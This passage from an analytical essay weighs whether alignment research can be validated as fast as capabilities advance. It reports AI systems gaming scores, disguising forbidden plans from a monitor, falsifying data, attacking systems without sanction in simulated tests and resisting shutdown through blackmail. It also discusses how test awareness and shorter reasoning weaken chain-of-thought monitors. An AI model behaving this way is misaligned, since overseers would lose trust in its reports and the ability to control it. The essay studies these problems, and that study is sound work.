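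People make these errors without AI, but the paper gives five reasons to expect that errors in AI-produced research will be harder to spot. The first is that training on human feedback removes the mistakes reviewers notice and leaves those they miss. Suppose an agent's work contains 100 errors, of which reviewers would catch 90, and training eliminates 80 of those 90. Reviewers now find 10 errors instead of 90, and may conclude that the agent has become far more reliable. But the 10 errors they can't catch remain, and now make up half the total instead of a tenth.

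Agents may also make mistakes that no person would, and a reviewer's experience of how colleagues go wrong is little help in catching these. Agents' errors are more likely to coincide, since copies of a model share blind spots. Agents also produce so much research that reviewers are under pressure to read quickly, and shared errors are harder to find among so many results. Finally, the alignment of a superintelligence might depend on arguments that people cannot follow, perhaps because the arguments use unfamiliar concepts or rest on patterns in more data than anyone could read.

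These reasons are not equally well supported. The last is a conjecture about systems that don't exist, while the reading pressure follows directly from the volume of work that agents already produce. The paper has no measurements comparing undetected errors in human and AI alignment research. It cites errors in current AI work, including persuasive but false mathematical proofs, and reports that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 per cent of the time on impossible coding tasks. People caught those errors, so they show that agents go wrong under pressure, but not that the mistakes escape review. Bowkis and colleagues accept that many errors are still fairly easy to catch, and expect that to change as agents take on work that is harder to verify. They also expect agents to start devising the alignment metrics, and a flaw in one metric would then spread to all the research that optimises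 for it.

### Ten papers that share an assumption

Even a set of flawless papers can support a wrong conclusion. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten such papers, each with evidence that the next agent isn't scheming, and all relying on the same framework for understanding how agents behave. They give no figures, but invented ones can show how much the shared framework matters.

Start from even odds that the agent is scheming, and let each paper halve them. If the papers are independent, the odds fall to (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 to 1,024, which is a probability of 1/1,025, about 0.1 per cent. Now suppose that all ten depend on one assumption, which still has a 10 per cent chance of being false after everyone has read them. If it is false, the papers carry no information and the probability of scheming is still one half. The overall probability is then

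0.9 × 1/1,025 + 0.1 × 1/2 ≈ 0.001 + 0.05, or about 5 per cent.

That is some 50 times the first figure, even though no single paper contains a mistake. More research of the same sort does not help much. Five such papers would leave a risk of 7.7 per cent, ten would leave 5.1, and a hundred would leave 5.0, because the second term does not depend on the number of papers. With ten papers, halving the doubt about the assumption from 10 per cent to 5 cuts the risk to about 2.6 per cent, a much larger reduction than another 90 papers would give.

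The 10 per cent may be too low if it was the researchers' estimate before the experiments. Suppose that tests built on a false assumption always give reassuring results. If the assumption is true, ten reassuring results in a row have only about an even chance, because a scheming agent would almost certainly have failed at least one test. The ten results are therefore partly evidence that the tests can't detect scheming. They should raise the doubt about the assumption to 0.1/(0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5) ≈ 18 per cent, and the risk of scheming to about 9 per cent.

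Researchers can allow for an overlap they know about, and this is easy when two papers use the same technique for examining a model's internals. But a group of papers can be dependent even when no two of them are, and the pattern can change suddenly if a new model gains an ability that the earlier papers assumed it lacked. Asking an agent to pick the few most important papers simplifies the calculation, but the result then depends on the agent's choice. Bowkis and colleagues think it may help to map these dependencies with methods such as the networks of conditional probabilities that safety engineers use. Reviewers could also discount all AI-produced research as a precaution, which would protect them from overconfidence but leave them close to the even odds they started with.

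Scalable oversight is a more ambitious answer. It covers methods for supervising work that people can't judge unaided, usually by dividing it into parts that they can. In debate, for example, two AI systems argue about a claim until a human judge has to settle only one decisive step. Bowkis and colleagues count scalable oversight among the leading approaches but doubt it for two reasons. First, existing methods assume that a person can give a clear and correct answer about each part, but some parts will still need difficult judgements, such as how much evidence an experiment on one model provides about whether a different model is scheming. Second, the methods lack a good way to recombine the parts. Debate suits a chain of deductions, in which the conclusion holds if every step does, but a safety assessment combines probabilities that overlap. A judge could correctly approve each of the ten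 papers and still arrive at an overall probability of 0.1 per cent instead of 5.

The other main approach is to train agents on tasks people can judge and hope the skill carries over to those they can't. An agent might learn to predict the results of existing honesty tests, and so become good at designing experiments that reveal dishonesty. But if the existing tests measure honesty badly, the agent will have learnt to predict a bad measure. Researchers would need either a theory of when skills carry over or some independent way to judge the harder task, which is the problem they began with. Carlsmith is more hopeful, because he thinks automating the empirical part of alignment research, which people can judge as normal science, would help a great deal with the rest. The two positions overlap, since Bowkis and colleagues agree that dividing a task is useful whenever the parts are easier to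 judge than the whole, and treat how often that holds in alignment research as an open question.

### Chain-of-thought monitoring, from 2025 to 2026

Evidence can also lose force from one model to the next, as the recent history of chain-of-thought monitoring shows. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, July 2025) called reading a model's written reasoning for signs of bad intent a "new and fragile opportunity". Its many authors included researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. A post introducing the paper described their hope of keeping reasoning readable for longer and using the time to study capable models and practise safety techniques "at an easier difficulty". The post also warned that the method might not scale to superintelligence.

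The hope was reasonable because a model has to write out its reasoning to succeed at a hard enough task, so a monitor can read the thoughts that the model actually relies on. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) repeats this argument and lists ways the benefit could be lost, including changes to training rewards and new architectures that reason without words. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, likewise warned that technical and commercial pressures could end the opportunity to monitor models this way.

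Test awareness was becoming a problem over the same period. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Hobbhahn (2025) of Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, reported a test awareness rate of 1 to 2 per cent in Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 20.6 per cent in some experimental models. He also reported that removing a model's awareness of being tested increased its covert harmful behaviour and that adding awareness reduced it, so some good behaviour in tests depended on the model believing it was being tested. *Where we are on evaluation awareness* says that Apollo could not fully complete its assessment of a later model, Claude Opus 4.6, because test awareness made the results too hard to interpret.

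Testers had some success in disguising their tests. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) simulated work inside an AI company to see whether four models would sabotage safety research. The models could not reliably distinguish the simulation from real deployment, so better disguises can restore some of a test's value, at least for the models of that time.

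On 3 September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes Astra as better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but harder to monitor. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says that Astra's chain of thought contains less evidence of misbehaviour than Sol's, mostly because it is shorter. Astra can also do much more without writing down any reasoning. UK AISI's tests suggest that the length of task it can manage this way may have grown about tenfold. This directly weakens the 2025 argument, because fewer tasks are now hard enough that the model has to write out its reasoning.

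OpenAI also measured how well models follow instructions about the form of their own reasoning, because monitoring that reasoning is less reliable if a model can shape it at will. For chains of thought of similar length, Astra succeeded 60.9 per cent of the time, Sol 16.1 per cent and the earlier GPT-5.5 1.7 per cent. Much of the worrying evidence comes from tests in which OpenAI told the model to avoid detection, and these are not evidence that it would do so without being told. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could conceal necessary reasoning inside unrelated text, and in one set of sabotage tests, a specialised monitor that saw both actions and reasoning missed almost nothing.

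Apollo tested a near-final version of Astra for three days. Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of one task, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. Astra's reasoning included a statement that it was being tested in 41.1 per cent of samples, compared with 27.7 per cent for GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning setting. At the highest setting, Astra's figure was 50.6 per cent. According to OpenAI, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way, given this awareness and the short testing period.

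Some of OpenAI's reassuring evidence relies on a shared assumption, as in the ten-paper example. The company reran 54,218 internal coding tasks with both models, and its monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. OpenAI identified misbehaviour by judging the chain of thought, which it describes in the same document as less revealing in Astra. Astra's count could therefore be lower partly because it writes down less of what would reveal misbehaviour. Excluding tasks in which either model mentioned being tested does not resolve this uncertainty, because a model can be aware of a test without mentioning it.

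Other results are based on the models' actions and do not depend on the chain of thought. In a test OpenAI wrote after Astra's training had finished, Sol tried to get around a warning or restriction in 64 per cent of runs and Astra in 19 per cent. This is better evidence of real improvement, though it still depends on the models behaving in tests as they do elsewhere.

By contrast, UK AISI's proxy gave an alarming result. The institute reported on 28 September that Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than previous OpenAI models. In the tests that the OpenAI system card describes, Astra did so in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. The institute found no case of Astra sabotaging safety research. The alarming result is as hard to interpret as the reassuring ones, because Astra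 often considered that the environment might be simulated. The institute doesn't yet know whether Astra attacks only when it correctly believes that nothing is real. If so, the result is much weaker evidence about real deployments.

A clean audit is weaker evidence when the model is harder to read. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the odds of misalignment are even before each audit, and that an audit would catch a misaligned model nine times in ten and never raises a false alarm. A clean result then lowers the probability of misalignment to 1/11, or about 9 per cent. If the next model is less readable and the same audit, done equally well, would catch misalignment only half the time, a clean result lowers the probability only to 1/3.

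Tools that examine a model's internal activity instead of its words might replace what monitoring has lost. OpenAI is investigating them, and a commenter on *The safe-to-dangerous shift is a fundamental problem for eval realism* pointed out that a scheming model would have to account for them. The same commenter suspected that training might instead produce simple habits that have much the same effect but involve no visible plotting for these tools to detect. The post notes that researchers would again need deployment data to validate an internal measure of test awareness, and Bowkis and colleagues count internal probes as one more alignment proxy. Still, another proxy is valuable if it fails for different reasons. If ten more papers were added to the first ten, resting on a separate assumption that also had a 10 per cent chance of being false, and the two assumptions failed independently,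 both would be false 1 per cent of the time. The risk of scheming would then fall from 5 per cent to about 0.5 per cent.

None of this proves that monitoring must keep getting worse. OpenAI is trying to find out whether it can reverse the decline in future training runs. But it says that if later models show similar declines, it would probably soon be much less confident that its present systems can detect many kinds of misbehaviour.

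### What a capability hold would buy

In the comparison of three policies, a capability hold closed the safety gap because 180 days of checking settled the findings about the newest model. If the doubters are right, that checking would settle only some of those findings. If the evidence about the newest model all rests on one doubtful assumption, the risk would be about 5 per cent after either 180 or 1,800 days of further tests.

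Rules that tie a slowdown to safety evidence face the same obstacle. Rodriguez (2026), a podcast host at 80,000 Hours, likes the idea of checkpoints that a company must pass before it makes a dangerous model more powerful, because the delay would last exactly as long as the problem. But she objects that checkpoints are only as good as the safety tests. A company that failed would not know when it could expect to pass, and a weak test might let a company through.

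A hold could still be worthwhile because researchers might use it to invent better methods, such as internal probes with known failure rates, a theory of how behaviour carries over from weak models to strong ones, or forms of oversight that account for correlated evidence. These would reduce doubt about the assumption, whereas more papers that share the assumption would not. But researchers can't schedule an invention the way they can schedule the clearing of a backlog, so a fixed hold might expire without better tests, leaving the developer with the same decision about the same risk.

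The view also casts doubt on comparisons of research speed. Griffin says success depends on whether people solve alignment for a given level of capability before that level arrives, and people could produce a great deal of alignment research while making almost no progress towards that. A company could then double its rate of validated findings, and so halve its lag according to the formula, without knowing any more about whether its next model is scheming.

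## Reply: many alignment findings can be checked in hours or days

The doubts about waiting apply most strongly to evidence that a very capable model is safe overall. Alignment researchers also spend much of their time on narrower questions, such as whether a training method makes a particular model lie less, and an experiment can often answer such a question by the next day. If many useful findings are of this kind, validation need not fall far behind capability research, and AI agents could shorten the lag by running more experiments. Anthropic tried using agents this way twice in 2026, first on a single research problem and then on ten known alignment failures.

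### Why optimists expect quick feedback

Optimists start from Carlsmith's view that alignment experiments are fast and inexpensive. Researchers can copy a model, retrain the copy and question it thousands of times in an afternoon, whereas drug researchers have to wait for patients' bodies to respond. Capability researchers work with the same software, but they often want a better large model, and testing an idea at that size takes a large training run. An alignment fix usually involves some extra training of an existing model.

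*Alignment is not solved* (Leike, 2026) gives recent progress as a second reason for optimism. The first models that companies trained heavily with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts at a task, often behaved badly. Claude Sonnet 3.7 cheated on programming tests, and OpenAI's o1 had high rates of deception in evaluations. In 2025, Leike was worried enough to write an internal memo, which he says did not age well. Over six months of that year, Anthropic's models greatly improved their results in automated auditing, in which one AI tries to provoke misbehaviour and another judges the conversation. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September, did much better than the models released in May, and Opus 4.5, released in November, did better still.

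Simple measures produced much of this improvement. To stop models from doing things like blackmailing people to avoid shutdown, Anthropic added some training examples, some reinforcement learning prompts and some synthetic data for the model that assigns rewards. From Sonnet 4.5 onwards, the measured rate of such behaviour was essentially zero.

Test awareness could also explain the better scores. As evidence against this, Leike reports that his colleagues found and removed a dataset that had made Opus 4.5 much more aware of being tested, and the resulting model was less aware and less misaligned. This is good evidence about Opus 4.5, but it is harder to extend to later models, given the test awareness that Apollo found in Opus 4.6 and GPT-6 Astra.

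Under Leike's plan, people need only build a model that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they trust to do it, rather than align a superintelligence themselves. Because the model's abilities would be close to theirs, they could still read and understand its work. He points out that several areas of alignment research already have a usable score. In areas without one, researchers could write a marking scheme, let agents optimise against it and fix the faults this exposes. They could also have models replicate the most interesting results many times.

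He also says that people are still doing alignment "on easy mode", because they can understand what models write. His team made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks in 2025 despite working on them for much of the year. A commenter on Leike's post objected that replication by closely related models won't catch the errors they share. The commenter added that an agent makes small judgements throughout its work, down to which graphs to plot, so nobody can check the fuzzy parts separately.

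Danger can also grow while scores improve. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), a blog post that sketches its author's intuitions, says that models are becoming more aligned on several measures, but not fast enough to keep up with the stakes, which rise with capability. If a new model misbehaves half as often but can do three times as much harm each time, the expected harm rises by half.

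### A strong student with a weak teacher

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) gave agents a problem with a clear score. People may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than they are. To simulate this, the researchers had a weak model label the training data for a stronger one. The weak model, Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, has about half a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), and the stronger one, Qwen3-4B-Base, has about four billion. In the main task, the models predicted which of two chat replies people preferred.

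Some of the teacher's labels are wrong, and a student that copies them all will do no better than its teacher. The task is to find a training method that brings out what the student could do with correct labels. The score is the *performance gap recovered*, or PGR:

PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) / (ceiling − teacher's score)

The ceiling is the score the student reaches when it trains on correct labels. Suppose the teacher gets 60 per cent of the questions right and the ceiling is 80 per cent. A student that gets 64.6 per cent has a PGR of 4.6/20 = 0.23, and one that gets 79.4 per cent has a PGR of 19.4/20 = 0.97.

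In the study, two researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier research, and the best reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents built on Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 within five days. The agents worked for 800 hours in total and cost about $18,000, or $22 an hour. Each training run took less than two hours, so an agent could learn the same day whether an idea had worked.

The comparison gave the agents advantages. They could invent new methods, while the two researchers tuned existing ones. If the researchers worked eight hours a day, they put in a combined 112 hours, about a seventh of the agents' total. People also gave each agent a different, deliberately vague direction to explore. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that without these directions, the agents soon settled on similar ideas. They still finished with almost three times the human score,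 but well short of the 0.97 they reached with directions.

The agents also found ways to cheat. They could submit predictions to a scoring server as often as they liked, so an agent could change its answer to one question and see whether the score rose. If it did, the new answer was correct. The agents did this for the five questions they were least sure about. In an extreme case, an agent trained models with many random seeds, picked the one that scored highest by luck and used it to train the next. Wen and colleagues had predicted none of this. They found that limiting submissions stopped the cheating only when the limit was around ten over hundreds of hours. They concede that their test set was essentially a validation set, which researchers use to choose between methods and so can't also use to independently test the method they chose.

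The better evidence comes from applying two methods that the agents had found on chat data to mathematics and coding. The researchers could adjust the settings but not the methods. The best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, about twice the human baseline. The second reached 0.75 on mathematics but made coding results worse, because it relied on the student's untrained guesses, which were much weaker there.

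Even an unseen test can share a flaw with the data an agent has practised on. One agent working directly on mathematics noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct, so it ignored the teacher and told the student to choose that answer. Agents working on coding ran the programs to see whether they worked. Anthropic says the team detected and disqualified these entries. Before that, methods that exploited patterns in the data had also done well on harder or differently sourced questions, because the same patterns held there. The researchers therefore recommend testing on entirely new datasets.

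In the one trial in production, the team applied an agent's method to Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's training system and gained 0.5 points on a held-out evaluation, which was within the noise. Anthropic's summary calls this the agents' most effective method, but the full report by Wen and colleagues identifies it as one with a PGR of 0.78. That method estimates how likely each of the teacher's labels is to be wrong, partly from the student's preferences, and trains the student on the corrected probabilities. If the full report is right, nobody tried the method with a PGR of 0.97 on Sonnet 4.

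The method failed because the production model's preferences between replies were too weak to correct the labels. The researchers tried only one simple way of reading those preferences and suspect a better one might work. One trial isn't enough to show whether the agents' methods work at scale, but here a good score on a small model did not predict a gain on a large one.

More encouragingly, Wen and colleagues report that they could still understand the agents' ideas, and that understanding and verifying them took far less time than coming up with them would have. They expect that the main bottleneck in alignment research will become designing evaluations that agents can optimise against without overfitting.

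### Ten alignment failures

For the August study, Chen and colleagues closed several of the loopholes. Agents now submitted a trained model instead of a list of answers, and they never saw the test questions. The operating system kept the held-out data out of their reach. Each of the ten failures had three to five benchmarks, and for each benchmark the researchers calculated the fraction of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

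fraction closed = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

An agent's overall score was the geometric mean of these fractions, which for three benchmarks is the cube root of their product. If a method closes 80, 80 and 10 per cent of the three gaps, the ordinary average is about 57 per cent, but the geometric mean is only 40. If it closes none of the third gap, the geometric mean is zero. An agent therefore can't earn a high score by fixing one version of a problem and ignoring the rest.

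Methods tuned to a single benchmark did not generalise. One team of agents worked on prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in the material it is reading, and optimised against only one benchmark. Its winning method closed 70.9 per cent of the gap on that benchmark, 2.0 per cent on a second and −11.9 per cent on a third, where it made the model worse. Three larger teams each used one jailbreak benchmark, and the average change from their winning methods was close to zero on tests they had not optimised against.

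Anthropic reports that, with several benchmarks, the agents' methods closed between 26 and 96 per cent of the gap, depending on the failure. For every failure, the top method also beat the untrained model on a held-out benchmark. The researchers chose each held-out benchmark to test the same mechanism in a new setting, and they treat lying under pressure and lying on instruction as different mechanisms. A good held-out result therefore shows that a fix carries over to new scenarios of the same kind, but doesn't show whether it stops other kinds of lying.

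The researchers then used the held-out scores to choose among the leading methods, so they needed another independent check of the choice. They used Petri, an auditing tool in which one AI invents a scenario and talks to the model for one, three or five turns. A judge scores the worst behaviour from 1 to 10, with 10 being the worst. The chosen methods improved on the untrained model for almost every failure and length of conversation. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was both auditor and judge, and Claude Opus 4.8 had devised the methods, so the two may miss the same problems.

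The size of the gain varied. In three-turn audits of prompt injection, the score fell from 8.7 to 2.1, which is 86 per cent of the 7.7 points it could have fallen. For deception it fell from 7.5 to 5.7, or 28 per cent of the possible drop, although the method had closed 82 per cent of the gap on the benchmarks. The two scales measure different things, and scoring a conversation by its worst moment is a harder test. Still, a developer who saw only the benchmark result would probably have expected a much more honest model.

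Chen and colleagues also audited methods from lower down the rankings. A middling deception method scored 5.4 in the audit, within the margin of error of the winner's 5.7. For prompt injection, the middling method improved the score by 6.2 points, compared with 6.6 for the winner. Above the middle of the ranking, methods with higher benchmark scores did little better in the audit. The researchers leave open whether optimizing further against the benchmarks no longer helps, the small models have reached their limit, or improvement continues too slowly to detect with four methods per failure.

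### How the agents beat 28 researchers

The human ideas came from 28 people who had worked on technical AI safety for 2.5 years on average and had each written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. They had up to eight hours per idea and submitted 30, covering seven failures. The study's team implemented each idea and trained the model three times with different random seeds. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to get ahead.

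Some of the human scores were easy to beat. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the check on general capability. On the other four, the agents took 8.6 hours on average. It is also hard to score above zero on the geometric mean on a first attempt, because a method scores zero if it leaves one benchmark unimproved. The human researchers could not see their results and try again.

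The agents tried roughly 150 methods per failure. Suppose that a person and an agent each have a 2 per cent chance of producing an excellent method on any single attempt. A person making four attempts would produce at least one about 8 per cent of the time, and an agent making 150 attempts would do so about 95 per cent of the time. Chen and colleagues therefore do not treat the result as a direct comparison of ability. They see it as support for a division of labour in which people choose the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods and people refine them.

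Whether the agents won through insight or persistence hardly matters for the speed of alignment research. They could persist because each attempt was quick and cheap to score, and an agent cost about $4 an hour to run, compared with $150 an hour for the researchers. The agents also didn't seem to need a human idea to start from. They did about as well in 30 runs that started from a human proposal as in 30 runs where they chose their own direction.

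The best of 150 noisy scores can be much too high. If 150 methods were equally good and each score had a random error with a standard deviation of 3 points, the top-scoring method would look about 8 points better than it was. A fresh test of that method removes this bias and takes only hours, so the audit results deserve more weight than the benchmark scores.

### Cheating, and losses that the checks allowed

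A monitor built on Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed the agents' work and reasoning and flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods (2.4 per cent) for cheating, some for more than one reason. In 26 cases, an agent had resubmitted the same model hoping to score higher by chance, which one agent described as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In ten, an agent had built training data that copied a benchmark's format, and in eight, an agent had tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer. Only one flagged method, a lucky resubmission, reached the top three in its ranking, and none was among the methods that the study reported.

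The 2.4 per cent includes only the cheating that the monitor caught. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of it, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such attempts in its reasoning, but warns that future models may not reveal them. The agents were also not trying hard to avoid detection.

The capability check allowed larger losses. It used 300 general knowledge questions, 200 mathematics problems and 200 tests of following instructions. It rejected a method only if the new model's 95 per cent confidence interval lay entirely below the old one's. For a model that gets 70 per cent of 200 questions right, the standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3/200) ≈ 3.2 points, so the interval extends about 6.4 points either way. Two such intervals stop overlapping only when the scores are about 13 points apart. The researchers put the real threshold at roughly 11 to 13 points.

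Instruction-following scores fell for all ten failures, and for five of them the drop was 9.5 to 12.0 points. The mathematics score fell by 10 points for the reward hacking method. Any one of these drops could be noise, but if rises and falls were equally likely, all ten instruction-following scores would fall only once in 1,024 times. Some of the ten share a starting model, so the true probability is somewhat higher. The rule was also lenient. Testing the difference between two scores directly would detect a drop of about 9 points with the same number of questions. Nine times as many questions would make a drop of about 3 points detectable, and this would probably be practical for ten finalists, if not for every attempt.

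Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) softened their wording in a later version of their paper, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They dropped "Reliably" from the original title and limited the claim to failures that researchers already know how to measure. The August text said that the methods preserved general capability. The later one says they "largely" did, and its abstract describes the human proposals as "one-shot". The main results are the same in both versions. The changes bring the claims closer to the evidence in the appendix, but Anthropic's own summary still says that the fixes worked "without degrading capabilities".

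Two week-long runs on larger models, with 32 and 72 billion parameters, show what can happen when agents optimise against such a check. The agents had to improve ten kinds of behaviour at once without making the model refuse more harmless requests. On the 32-billion-parameter model, the best accepted method scored 21.6 and the best rejected one 48.0. Of the 73 rejected submissions, 69 failed the refusal check, because refusing more often is the easiest way to look safer. The best accepted method only just passed. Its refusal rating was 1.047, compared with 1.011 for the untrained model, and the lower end of its confidence interval was exactly the limit of 1.024. After hundreds of attempts, a winner that close to the limit probably does refuse slightly more than the untrained model.

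Each of these runs used twelve agents with eight GPUs apiece for seven days, or 12 × 8 × 168 = 16,128 GPU-hours. Training all 1,601 small-model methods once takes about 800 GPU-hours. Alignment experiments need little compute when small models are enough, but much more when researchers need to know whether a fix works on a large model.

### A weaker model trains a stronger one

The same team also ran an experiment closer to what a developer would want from automated alignment research. They asked Claude Sonnet 5 to reduce ten alignment failures at once in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly stronger model. Sonnet 5 scores 156 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number, and the early Opus scores 158. The early Opus had already been trained on some alignment-relevant data, but it had not received most of Anthropic's usual alignment training.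 To keep the work quick, the team let Sonnet 5 create training data but not new training methods.

In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 solutions. The best used around 2,400 examples and closed 65 per cent of the gap to a perfect audit score. The released Opus 4.8, after full alignment training, closed 72 per cent. Chen and colleagues compare the 2,400 examples with the hundreds of thousands or more that published open models have used. Anthropic calls the solution roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its own production procedure, but that procedure has to make a model behave well in many situations outside these ten failures.

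In this experiment, Sonnet 5 optimised the Petri score directly. In the main study, Petri was a separate check, and large gains on the optimised benchmarks sometimes came with only modest gains in the Petri audit. The 65 per cent could likewise overstate how well the model would do on another test. The researchers did reject solutions that made the model more aware of being tested or more likely to refuse harmless requests, which rules out two easy ways of raising the score. The result is good early evidence that a model can quickly reduce known failures in a slightly stronger one, but much weaker evidence that it could do so in a successor far stronger than itself.

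### How much of the validation lag remains

These experiments contradict the premise that alignment findings in general take long to validate. A developer can learn within days that a training method makes a particular model less likely to obey hidden instructions, including in new scenarios and under audit. Such findings are useful because agents that resist hidden instructions are safer to use as researchers. It takes longer to find out whether the improvement lasts and whether it covers the failures that matter most.

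Chen and colleagues did not test whether the gains survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. For small models, a team could probably check this within days or weeks by training the ten improved models further on programming and repeating the benchmarks. Anthropic has released the code, so outside researchers could do it too. For a new frontier model, the further training itself may cause most of the delay.

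Failures that appear only over days of work also take longer to check, because running trials in parallel doesn't shorten any single trial. Other failures have no benchmark, because they are new or were too minor in earlier models for anyone to measure, so agents have no score to improve.

The more of validation that consists of this slower evidence, the less automation can shorten it. Suppose the 180-day validation in the earlier example consists of 60 days of experiments that agents can speed up and 120 days of later training and long trials. If agents do the experiments 20 times as fast, validation still takes 60/20 + 120 = 123 days, a speed-up of only about 1.5. If the slower evidence takes just 20 of the 180 days, validation falls to 160/20 + 20 = 28 days, a speed-up of about 6.4. To keep up with capability research that has become four times as fast, a developer would have to finish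 validation in 45 days, which faster experiments alone can't achieve if the slower evidence takes longer than that.

Chen and colleagues suggest ways to reduce the slower part. Researchers could look for short tests that predict the results of long ones, or train a model to forecast which methods will work, and then run long trials only on the most promising methods. They could also use the failures of past models to predict new failures in the next generation, so that a benchmark is ready when those models arrive. Each tool would need checking against long trials and real failures before a developer could rely on it, but it could then save time on many findings.

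## Reply: capability gains are harder to confirm than scores suggest

Long trials delay capability research as well as alignment research. The argument for a widening gap assumes that developers can confirm most capability gains quickly. Rohin Shah, a research scientist on Google DeepMind's technical safety team, questions that assumption in the comments on *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?*, which forecasts that capability research will speed up first.

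### Testing an AI on week-long tasks

Shah imagines an AI that does well at most tasks that take a week. Giving it difficult tasks is the obvious way to test whether a new training method has improved it, but that would take a very long time. A developer can try to make such tests faster, or find a proxy for ability that is quicker to measure and use it to guide research.

He concedes two exceptions. Researchers who work on the efficiency of training or running a model hold its abilities constant and try to cut the cost, so they don't need to measure ability at all. Pre-training, in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text, already has a good proxy called perplexity. If p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities that the model gave to the n words that actually came next, then

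perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

A model that gives every correct word a probability of 1/10 has a perplexity of 10, and one that gives 1/8 has a perplexity of 8. Researchers can calculate perplexity on stored text without setting the model any tasks, even if it can do long ones. Another commenter doubted that perplexity would last as a proxy, because pre-training data may start to run out in the early 2030s.

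The other areas of capability research have no such workaround. They include post-training, which turns a text predictor into an assistant or agent, and agent scaffolding, the software that gives a model tools and manages its work. Shah expects measurement to become a growing problem in these areas as longer tasks deprive researchers of a direct test. He thinks alignment research will suffer less, because its "natural" test, giving an AI enough power to take over and seeing whether it does, was never an option. Alignment researchers already rely on proxies, many of which are short.

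The wait depends on how long a task takes an agent, but METR rates tasks by how long they take a skilled person. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says that agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete. At five times human speed, an agent would finish a 40-hour working week in 8 hours and a 2,000-hour working year in 400 hours, or about 17 days of continuous work. Developers can also run many trials at once. The objection is therefore fairly weak for tasks that take a person a week, and much stronger for tasks that take a person a year or include a step an agent can't speed up, such as a large training run.

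At present, METR usually takes at least one to two weeks to evaluate a model. Running the tests should take only about a day, with six attempts at each task and about 1,000 runs in all. The evaluation takes longer because the software breaks, some tasks need fixing and people have to review runs in which the model may have cheated.

### Too few long tasks

Before anyone can test a model on long tasks, someone has to write the tasks and find out how long they take people. METR's best-known measure, the *50 per cent time horizon*, is the length of task at which a model should succeed half the time. METR fits a curve to each model's results:

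probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the model's horizon, and β sets how steeply the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, that probability is one half. The estimate of h is most reliable when the test includes many tasks both shorter and longer than h.

In January, METR (2026) had 228 tasks, only 31 of which would take a person eight hours or more. It had measured human times for just 5 of those 31 and estimated the rest. In a March post on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) added that no task was longer than 30 hours, and that about 80 per cent of such estimates fall within a factor of four of the true length. A task listed at 8 hours might therefore take anywhere from 2 to 32 hours.

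With so few long tasks, small changes can shift the estimate a lot. METR put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. Leaving out the tasks that METR had made public reduced this to 7 hours 11 minutes, mainly because the model had done very well on a handful of them. Strangely, the estimate would also have fallen, to 9 hours, if the model had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its occasional failures on these easy tasks made the fitted curve shallower, so the curve reached 50 per cent success at a longer task length. METR had also just corrected a modelling mistake, and the correction cut recent estimates by up to 20 per cent. It still considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty, often changing estimates by a factor of two in either direction.

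A steady doubling time for AI time horizons also need not mean steady progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally difficult for them. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

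METR has since extended its tests. On 20 November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added more open-ended work and tasks that take people far longer than the old ones. In one new task, models had to design AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the results useful.

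This checking is slow because the tests take time to write. A developer can run a finished set of tasks in a day, but experts may need months to write harder ones, and METR's result suggests that AI can't yet write them instead. Alignment researchers face the same delay, since agents could optimise against Anthropic's ten failures only after people had chosen the benchmarks.

### Cheating, and tests with wrong answers

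Some capability results would remain doubtful however long the evaluators waited. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same software. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that spelt out the expected answer. In another it used its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

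| How METR counted detected cheating | 50 per cent time horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
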